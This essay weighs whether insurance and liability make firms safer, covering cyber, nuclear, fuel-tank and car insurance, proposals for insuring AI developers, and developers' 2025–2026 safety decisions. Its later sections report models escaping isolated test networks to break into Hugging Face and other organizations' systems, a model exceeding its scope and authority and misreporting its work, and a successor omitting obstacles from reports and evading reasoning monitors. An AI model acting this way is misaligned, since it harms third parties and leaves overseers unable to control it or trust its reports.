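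In a condensed version of their argument published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss that doesn't happen. Competition also gives insurers a reason to prevent losses. If a precaution costs a firm $1,000 a year and prevents $3,000 of expected claims, an insurer that knows this can require the precaution, cut the premium by $2,000 and keep the other $1,000. The customer also ends up $1,000 better off. Many firms don't know how much a precaution is worth until an insurer prices it.

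Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that an insurer can keep the gain from making a customer safer. As Trout summarizes the point, a rival can wait until the customer is safer and then offer it a lower premium. Sceptics also argue that others miscount insurers' successes, because much of what insurers do only offsets moral hazard. If buying insurance raised a firm's expected accidents from ten to fourteen, and the insurer's inspections cut them to eleven, the inspections would have worked, but the firm would still expect one more accident than it did without insurance.

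Avraham and Porat (2023) are even more pessimistic. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, they argue that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents this year, but insurers as a group need risk to persist because people don't buy cover against a danger that no longer exists.

If Ben-Shahar and Logue are right, premiums should closely follow the precautions firms take, insurers should spend money on inspections and research, and insured firms should have fewer accidents than similar uninsured firms. If Abraham and Schwarcz are right, premiums should mostly follow crude traits such as a firm's size, insurers should spend little on checks, and accidents should be no less common than without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz do accept that insurers specializing in one industry can reduce losses. Both sides expect insurers to use questionnaires, deductibles and some discounts, so finding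 these in a market doesn't show which side is right.

### Cyber insurance before ransomware

Insurance against computer attacks grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law that made companies report thefts of personal data, and people who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put the average breached firm's legal costs at $1.07m, detection and investigation at $990,000, and notification at $170,000. Insurers sold policies to cover these costs and later extended them to other attacks.

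In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward firms that used them, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Insurers also rewrite their policies every year, while a regulation can take many years to pass.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) but forget to switch it on for some old accounts. A premium based on revenue gives the company no reason to fix these faults.

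Insurers could have checked customers more thoroughly, but competition made this hard to sell. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments short, and insurers that insisted on thorough ones risked losing customers to rivals. Premiums were also small. Trout reports that a cyber policy typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit each year, or $5,000 to $50,000 for $10m of cover. A thorough inspection by outside specialists could use up the whole premium, and the customer might leave a year later. Insurers assess policies with limits above about $100m much more closely.

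Abraham and Schwarcz would have predicted these results. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

### What ransomware losses changed

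In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and became stricter about precautions. Multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder) are now widely regarded as essential for getting cover.

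Replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) cites these requirements in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* as proof that insurers can find lasting precautions for a changing technology. He adds that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and get information from cloud companies, so they depend less on an annual questionnaire. This improvement addresses part of the complaint about false or careless answers. But it came after large losses, when insurers were short of capacity and customers had fewer insurers to choose from. If competition becomes fierce again, insurers will face the same pressure as before to ask for less.

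Trout blames the sudden losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly on the pandemic, which nobody had priced in. That explanation is incomplete if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that the surge began in 2019. His claim that insurers usually price the market as a whole well enough to stay profitable is better supported. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3bn in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of only 32.4%. Trout gives 40–60% as the usual target, so they may have charged too much. They also limited their losses by excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign states. An insurer can therefore be profitable without knowing which customers are careful.

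Insurance can also attract criminals, because a firm with cover for ransoms may be more likely to pay them. A firm that improves its defences may only divert attackers to other firms. Its insurer then pays fewer claims, but the total harm is no lower.

### Do the required controls work?

Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* describes an analysis by Marsh, a large insurance broker. For every 25% increase in the use of endpoint detection on laptops and workstations, the chance of a breach fell by 10%. Firms whose authentication could resist phishing (tricking staff into giving away their login) were 9% less likely to suffer an attack than firms with weaker authentication. Insurance Portal adds that Marsh's 2025 report stressed how fully a firm had deployed each control, not just whether it had it.

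*What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, published by the security company Team Cymru, describes researcher Daniel Woods's study of investigators' reports on cyber incidents. About half of the incidents began with VPNs (software that connects staff to the office network from outside) or firewalls. Stolen logins and a failure to enforce multi-factor authentication explained around 40–60% of incidents. In most of the others, attackers got in through known flaws that the firm had not yet fixed. Requiring multi-factor authentication therefore addresses a common cause of loss, though it would prevent less than 40–60% of incidents if some intruders found another way in.

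Marsh's percentages may overstate what endpoint detection achieves, because they rely on customers' answers about their own security, and a firm that installs the software everywhere is probably careful in other ways. They also measure the effect of a control, not how many firms adopted it because of an insurer. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but firms had other reasons to adopt it, including the attacks themselves. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank funded by insurers, says the evidence suggests that insurers influence their customers' security. It also reports that 92% of reported losses in one global study fell within the cover, which shows that insurers pay but not that they influence security.

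A better test would compare firms that barely met an insurer's requirements with firms that barely missed them, or insured firms with similar uninsured ones. Without such a comparison, we can reasonably credit insurers with spreading a few basic controls after 2020, but not with making insured firms safer than they would have been without insurance.

### When lawyers run the investigation

An insurer should learn from every claim which safeguard failed. But cyber insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation after an attack, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want the safeguards recorded, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. Trout adds that lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the firm that was attacked.

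The insurer may save money on that lawsuit, but the firm doesn't learn what to fix. The insurer's claims data also don't show which safeguards were in place, so the insurer can't tell which ones deserve a discount. This is the most serious problem in the record of cyber insurance, because it reduces liability without reducing the danger.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. The report would help insurers learn from the incident, but a firm facing a lawsuit will resist writing it unless the law limits its use in court. Trout's own remedy is to make incident disclosure mandatory and hold firms liable regardless of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

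### The layers of nuclear insurance

In the nuclear industry's early days, insurers would not cover power plants because one accident could cost more than they could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has amended many times. The Act now provides layers of coverage for damage outside an American plant.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500m per site |
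| Shared contributions after an accident | The owners of all large reactors | Up to about $158m per reactor, or roughly $15bn |
| Anything beyond that | Nobody in advance; Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The operator's insurance pays for this damage even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. In its strict form, which Trout calls exclusive liability, victims can claim only from the operator. Either way, insurers do not have to set aside capacity for a dozen companies that might all be sued over one accident. After the most serious accidents, the operator also gives up the defence that it took reasonable care.

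The second layer gives reactor owners an unusual reason to want one another's plants inspected, because after a very large accident at one plant, every owner may have to pay $158m for each of its reactors. But an owner whose carelessness caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others. About 95 reactors share the layer, so that owner pays around 1% of it for each reactor it owns, and nothing above the limit. Fear of losing the plant itself probably does more than this liability to keep an owner careful.

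Two specialist insurers serve the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of ordinary insurance companies, provides the first layer of insurance. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on what the inspectors find. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, owned by its customers, and covers damage to their plants. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as regulators involve mutuals. A mutual's customers gain directly from fewer losses, and they know enough about the work to notice when another member is careless.

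### How much of nuclear safety came from insurers

Trout says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and credits insurers with a significant part of the decline. But insurers were not the only ones inspecting the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant, stations its own inspectors there and can order it to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission tightened its rules, and the operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every plant was subject to the insurers, the regulator and the institute at the same time, so there is no comparison group of reactors that had the regulator but not the insurers.

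The size of the incentives suggests that the regulator mattered more than the liability premium. The premium is a little over $1m a year for a site with one reactor. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells almost $1m of electricity a day. Halving the premium would therefore save less than one day's sales, while the regulator can shut a reactor for months. The insurers' engineers may still find faults that government inspectors miss, and refusing cover is a stronger threat than raising its price. But insurers have worked alongside strict public regulation, so the record cannot show what they would achieve without it.

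Nuclear insurance also offers evidence on whether anyone can price a catastrophe with almost no data. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor years (one reactor running for one year), while the estimate in a government study was once in 20,000. He considers the insurers' estimate roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. If it means a melted core, a fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years would be expected to have ten such incidents by the insurers' estimate and 0.2 by the government's. Large American power reactors have had one, at Three Mile Island. On that measure the insurers were too pessimistic by about as much as the government was too optimistic, although the insurers may have been closer for the reactors of the 1970s, before the reforms.

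Such caution is useful for an insurer. An insurer that overestimates the risk will demand more precautions than necessary, but it can still pay when an accident happens.

### Fuel tanks and crash tests

The clearest measurement of what risk-rated premiums do comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations, which can leak into drinking water. Tank owners have to show they could pay for a cleanup. Many American states helped them with public funds that charged everyone about the same, however old or leaky the tank. In the mid-1990s Michigan ended its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. Neighbouring states kept their funds.

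Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used fourteen years of data to compare leaks at individual facilities before and after a switch to private insurance. They found that the switch reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved more than $400m in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Owners facing higher premiums closed or replaced their worst tanks before they leaked.

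This is strong evidence for risk-rated premiums over flat ones. It does not settle the dispute between the law professors, because it compares two kinds of cover. Abraham and Schwarcz could reply that the public fund had created the carelessness that private insurers then reduced. Tanks are also easy to judge, since an insurer can check a tank's age, material and leak detectors cheaply, and none of these changes from month to month.

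In other studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, coverage sometimes seems to have made firms more careless about small, frequent spills, but it seems to have reduced harm from large accidents. The second result fits his view that insurers work harder when a single claim could hurt them.

Competing car insurers jointly pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In one of its tests, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with 40% of its front. The institute has found that the driver of a car with the best rating on this test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than the driver of a car with the worst. For side impacts, the figure is 70%. Because buyers can see the ratings, carmakers redesign their cars to earn good ones.

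Safer cars reduce every insurer's claims, so no single insurer could have recovered the cost of these tests from its own customers. Insurers solved that problem by paying for the research together. But the institute's percentages don't measure what insurers achieved, because cars with good ratings can differ from others in ways the test doesn't capture, and the federal government has published its own crash-test results since the late 1970s. Trout says insurers' research and their lobbying for compulsory airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but better roads, seat belts and medicine also did.

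Insurers have also changed how people drive. In a study that Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and then became 30% safer still. Only the 30% improvement is an effect of monitoring; the initial difference is selection, though an insurer could benefit from either.

### Copying the nuclear model for AI

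In 2024 Trout proposed liability rules for AI developers, modeled on those for nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. It alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, and it would have to carry insurance.

Each of these terms has a drawback. Exclusive liability makes it clear whom to sue, but a deployer that removed the payment cap from its invoice agent would owe nothing for the resulting losses, so it would have less reason to keep the cap. The developer would have to enforce such precautions by contract or by cutting off access. The limit has a larger drawback. For the earlier model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a $2bn limit would cut the expected payment from $100m to $200,000. Trout replies that beyond a certain size, higher damages probably don't make firms or insurers any more careful. This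 is plausible for managers who ignore remote dangers, but it is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with his argument that insurers do consider them.

Trout's later plan would require the largest developers to buy catastrophe cover with a limit of about $2bn or more, from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength. Policies could not exclude dangers such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout contrasts this with a broad rule that would make many firms buy $100m of general AI cover. Under that rule, he expects that insurers would compete for business, exclude catastrophes where allowed and wait to learn the risk from claims, as they did in cyber.

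Ordinary insurers would probably not sell the larger cover at any price. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that limits of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6–10% of the limit a year, and that insurers would not offer much more than $500m. If they did sell $2bn of cover at the same rates, it would cost $120m to $200m a year. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual insurer and pay premiums based on their risk. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool, at higher premiums.

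A mutual of AI developers would have very few members, unlike the nuclear one. If five developers each paid $160m a year, they would contribute $800m in the first year, and a $2bn claim that year would leave the mutual $1.2bn short. If they instead copied the nuclear industry's shared contributions, each would owe $3bn to raise the $15bn that reactor owners can raise at $158m per reactor. An accident that frightened investors could leave all five struggling to pay at the same time.

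Trout concedes that pooling does not work well for such risks. He values the insurer for its inspections, and a small membership helps with those because the insurer can study five developers closely. It is less certain to be strict with them. Trout notes that no single member would control the board, but if all five wanted to release models quickly, the board would want that too. Nuclear operators also faced a regulator that could close a plant, and a mutual for AI would need something similar.

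*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a larger role for the state. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. This would solve the shortage of capacity. But the pool would cover frequent losses, which give insurers the least reason to inspect, and the government would cover the extreme losses, which developers most need an incentive to prevent. Unless the government charged more for riskier models, developers would have little reason to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The government would find such prices hard to set. Cyber insurers have asked for a federal guarantee at various times, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it remains unclear which attacks it should cover or what insurers should do in return.

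### Pricing a system that keeps changing

All these plans assume that somebody can judge the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it, because firms have little reason to report AI failures and an attack may leave no sign that AI was involved. They make an exception for risks such as car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to be counted. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey and Abraham (2025) are more hopeful, and expect insurers to provide AI cover as they have for earlier new liabilities. This is consistent with Abraham's scepticism, since insurers can sell cover without making anyone safer.

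Trout argues that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live system to see how it responds, which nobody could do to a reactor. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores in place of missing claims data and to share incident records. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which drew lessons from pooled malpractice claims and helped to reduce deaths sharply.

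Testing works best for faults that are fairly common. If an agent completes 30,000 independent, realistic tasks without a failure, the insurer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. That is useful for assessing the risk of wrong payments, but much less useful for assessing the risk of a disaster that might occur once in a hundred million tasks, or only when a skilled attacker tries something new. The count of tasks also starts again when the developer replaces the model. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

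Trout argues that even crude pricing could help. A premium based on how widely a firm deploys its agents would discourage excessive deployment, much as a flat premium does in the models, though it would give the firm no incentive to take more care. Insurers could partly make up for that by requiring certain precautions as a condition of cover, if they knew which precautions worked.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it would hurt the people it is meant to protect. This objection applies less to a rule limited to a few wealthy developers than to one covering every business that uses AI.

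In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil argues for compulsory insurance over another private scheme, in which developers choose among licensed auditors. He says that an insurer has its own capital at stake, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest. He is right about the auditor, but cyber insurers also had their own capital at stake, and they still relied on questionnaires because customers could switch to another insurer.

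### Whether insurance delays regulation

A government that expects insurers to manage a danger may put off learning about it. In cybersecurity, the experts whom the government gathered in 2012 expected insurers to collect data on attacks, and President Biden did not sign a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff believe this delay kept both regulators and insurers from learning much of what they might have. They want AI rules that require reporting, audits and tests from the start.

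Trout takes the danger seriously but thinks private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers sometimes develop a precaution and then ask the government to require it of everyone, as they did with airbags, and an industry may police itself better when it fears the government will step in. The nuclear case supports him, since strict regulation and specialist insurers have coexisted for decades.

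Schwarcz and Wolff agree with the other side, Trout and colleagues, that companies should report AI incidents, and reporting can start before an insurance market develops. Trout and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents. For the rest, they propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one American pilots use to report their mistakes. CSIS proposes a federal database on the same model and calls it the cheapest of its recommendations.

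## How AI developers have acted under commercial pressure

In the economic models, a firm that loses sales while it tests will skip the tests unless the threat of damages, demand from customers or a rule offsets the loss. The largest AI developers faced that choice repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. They sometimes gave testers less time or relaxed their own safety policies, and at other times stopped training or withheld a finished model. Most of this information comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and how to explain it.

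### Testing time and safety promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts can be true, since automated tests quickly check for known dangers but finding new ones takes time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

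In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. It added a clause reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

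A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model. The clause might also deter the rival from cutting its safeguards, since it would gain less if OpenAI then did the same. But the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor, and the public bears the harm if both cut back.

The 2025 wording may change, as OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards before release.

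In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the race model in which teams know each other's strength and the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The change makes sense if a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead, but any developer can believe that its rivals are less careful.

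### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages. A finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. They protect a company from shareholders who might later claim it hid a danger. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the danger to occur, and the passages on how Anthropic makes money are more informative.

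Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Anthropic's warning that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in about 26 weeks, six more weeks of testing would use up almost a quarter of that time. The loss would be smaller if the model went on sale later but stayed competitive for as long. Developers can't easily rely on that, because no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long.

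A delay would reduce Anthropic's income without reducing most of its bills. The company has committed at least $417bn to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how well its models sell. Customers mostly pay according to how much they use, so slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash, as it acknowledged in a passage summarized by NDTV Profit. The firm in the invoice example lost only sales when it stopped to test, but a developer with fixed bills this large also risks being unable to pay them.

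Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that it would recognize every ability it should restrict, or that its safeguards would be adequate. It also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that its models contribute to its research, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Catalini and colleagues predicted much the same.

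Anthropic also conceded that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after the model was in use. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* treats this as an admission that the public does part of the testing. The criticism is fair, but the passage the article quotes also gives a commercial reason to test early, because Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain a faulty model "at significant expense".

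Anthropic's shareholders will have limited power to demand faster releases. In his blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could accept a costly delay against other investors' wishes. But they would still face competition for customers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

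### Harm before any sale

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off the usual safeguards and confined the models to an isolated network, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used accounts at four other services. One was a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

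On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then reviewed what its agents had done online, and by October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* lists governments and universities among those affected, and reports OpenAI's warning that its agents might have bypassed security or made services less available.

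These incidents harmed third parties before any sale. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers had no chance to refuse to buy it. A rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped an accident that happened during a test, and an insurance premium based on how many agents a firm has deployed would not have reflected the risk. The risk came from the testing itself, so preventing harm depended on controlling the models during the test.

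OpenAI had some warning before the hack. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report the company's finding that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. OpenAI later wrote that early signals could have led to an earlier response, but that this was clear only in hindsight. Keeping those tests offline until engineers had closed the route would probably have been a small burden compared with what followed, which would make this a preventable failure.

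Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, stop it and reconstruct what had happened. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing power and full records of what the agents did, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that the two companies were having good talks. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian summary of the interview, says he wanted the computing power to develop better cyber defences, so the $100m was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI's account describes help with the investigation and access to its models for defensive work, but no payment.

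Delangue also said that he did not want to sue. Hugging Face had about 200 employees and neither the means nor the wish to spend years in court against a much larger company. The victim had noticed the harm, the developer had admitted that its models caused it, and the developer had ample money, so most of the usual obstacles to a claim were missing. The threat of a lawsuit was still weak because suing would have cost the victim too much. The other organizations were probably in a worse position, since some of them may not have known about the intrusion until OpenAI told them. A developer that expected to pay damages to everyone it warned would have a reason to look less hard for victims.

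Even the full $100m would have been a small penalty, less than 0.01% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. The delays OpenAI imposed on itself may well have cost it more.

### Pauses and a withheld model

Developers also gave up time when no rule forced them to. The main cases from the second half of 2026 are in the table.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
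|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The July break-in, and signs that Astra could be dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' cyber abilities; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Work on security and alignment |
| Meta, by mid-September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
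| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it abandoned | The model did not stay within its instructions and authority as well as OpenAI wanted |
| Anthropic, by December | The first stage of training new models, for six weeks | None reported, but unrelated to security incidents |

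The August pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI therefore protected its current sales while slowing work on the models it would sell later.

The pause was still expensive. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a sum. Automated detectors now watch the models during training and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring takes about 20%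 as much computing power as the work being monitored, so each $100m of such work needs about $20m of monitoring. OpenAI has to keep paying for this after a pause ends, while a less careful rival can avoid the expense.

The September pause ended on 1 October. During it, OpenAI set teams of AI agents against its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents could escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and blocked internet access. The pause had practical value because it exposed faults that OpenAI had not known about, only a few weeks after the August overhaul.

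Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best freely downloadable models trail the leading paid ones by about four months. OpenAI gave up at most about a fifth of that lead, and probably less, because some training continued in August. Anthropic's six-week delay would amount to about a third. These are real losses, but they don't show what a developer would do if safety required a delay of a year.

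GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a product because of test results. OpenAI said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, though the timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so the delay cost it less than delaying a launch normally would.

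The successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay level while the models become more capable.

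The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI had fixed the faults in GPT-6.1. But one of those faults was in how GPT-6.1 reported its work, and the new release did worse on a closely related measure than the model already on sale. OpenAI was willing to wait for improvements, but it released the new model without requiring improvement on every measure.

### The reasons developers gave

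These cases contradict the simplest race models, which predict that no firm will slow down alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI's reasons for pausing are harder to establish.

In its August statement, OpenAI gave security, monitoring and evidence of alignment as the reasons for its decision, and did not mention damages or insurance. This omission is weak evidence that neither played a part, because a company that might face lawsuits has good reason not to discuss them in public. OpenAI's lawyers may also have influenced the decision without being mentioned in the announcement.

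OpenAI was still holding back its largest training run on 18 August, two weeks after Delangue had said he did not want to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit from him cannot explain the delay. Fear of claims by other victims could explain it, and so could fear of new laws, since officials and the press were by then paying much closer attention to the developers. OpenAI may also have feared a worse accident, because its models had just escaped.

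OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools only after the break-in. If expected damages had been the main influence, one would expect the company to have taken this precaution earlier. But the delay could also be explained by the company having underestimated the danger.

Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. This shared risk gives each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave, but also weakens its own reason to be careful. If an accident cost five developers $10m each in lost business, the one that caused it would bear only a fifth of the total.

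Anthropic listed lawsuits among its risks and warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, but it did not connect either to a decision about a particular model. Liability may have had some influence on releases, but the public record from 2026 contains no case in which a developer said that expected damages or an insurer's terms had made it wait.

### Whether customers pay for safety

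Anthropic tells business customers how seriously it takes safety, so it evidently believes that safety helps sales. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra partly on how closely the documents it writes follow the user's directions. For business customers, safety and quality overlap. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices wants the agent to stay within its authority and report honestly on what it did, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 fell short on both. Commercial pressure can therefore favour delaying a release, because a careless agent would annoy paying customers.

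Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were persistent and resourceful, qualities many buyers want in an agent working on their own problems. A buyer would pay to avoid being the victim or being held responsible, but gains little from knowing that the developer's tests never accessed anyone else's computers.

Sales figures alone don't show how much buyers value safety. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Buyers pay more for Claude than for the cheapest alternatives, perhaps because it is more capable, safer or easier to use. Price also matters to them. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut those of its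 Claude Opus models by 20% in September.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, from 145% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes this to users disliking several of its models, a strong new rival, Astra, and problems with data retention on its Fable model. If this reading is right, a reputation for safety did not protect Anthropic when customers preferred another company's product. Data retention can also create a conflict between safety and sales, because records of user activity help a developer investigate misuse, but many businesses want their data deleted.

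The 20% cost of monitoring gives some idea of how large a safety premium would have to be. If an AI service sells for $100 and the model costs $40 to run, monitoring all of its use at that rate would add $8, so customers would have to pay 8% more to cover it. A business might accept that for an agent with access to its bank account, but it would be less likely to do so for a tool that summarizes meetings, especially when a Chinese company sells a competing model at half the price of Claude Opus.

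### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down further unless its rivals do the same.

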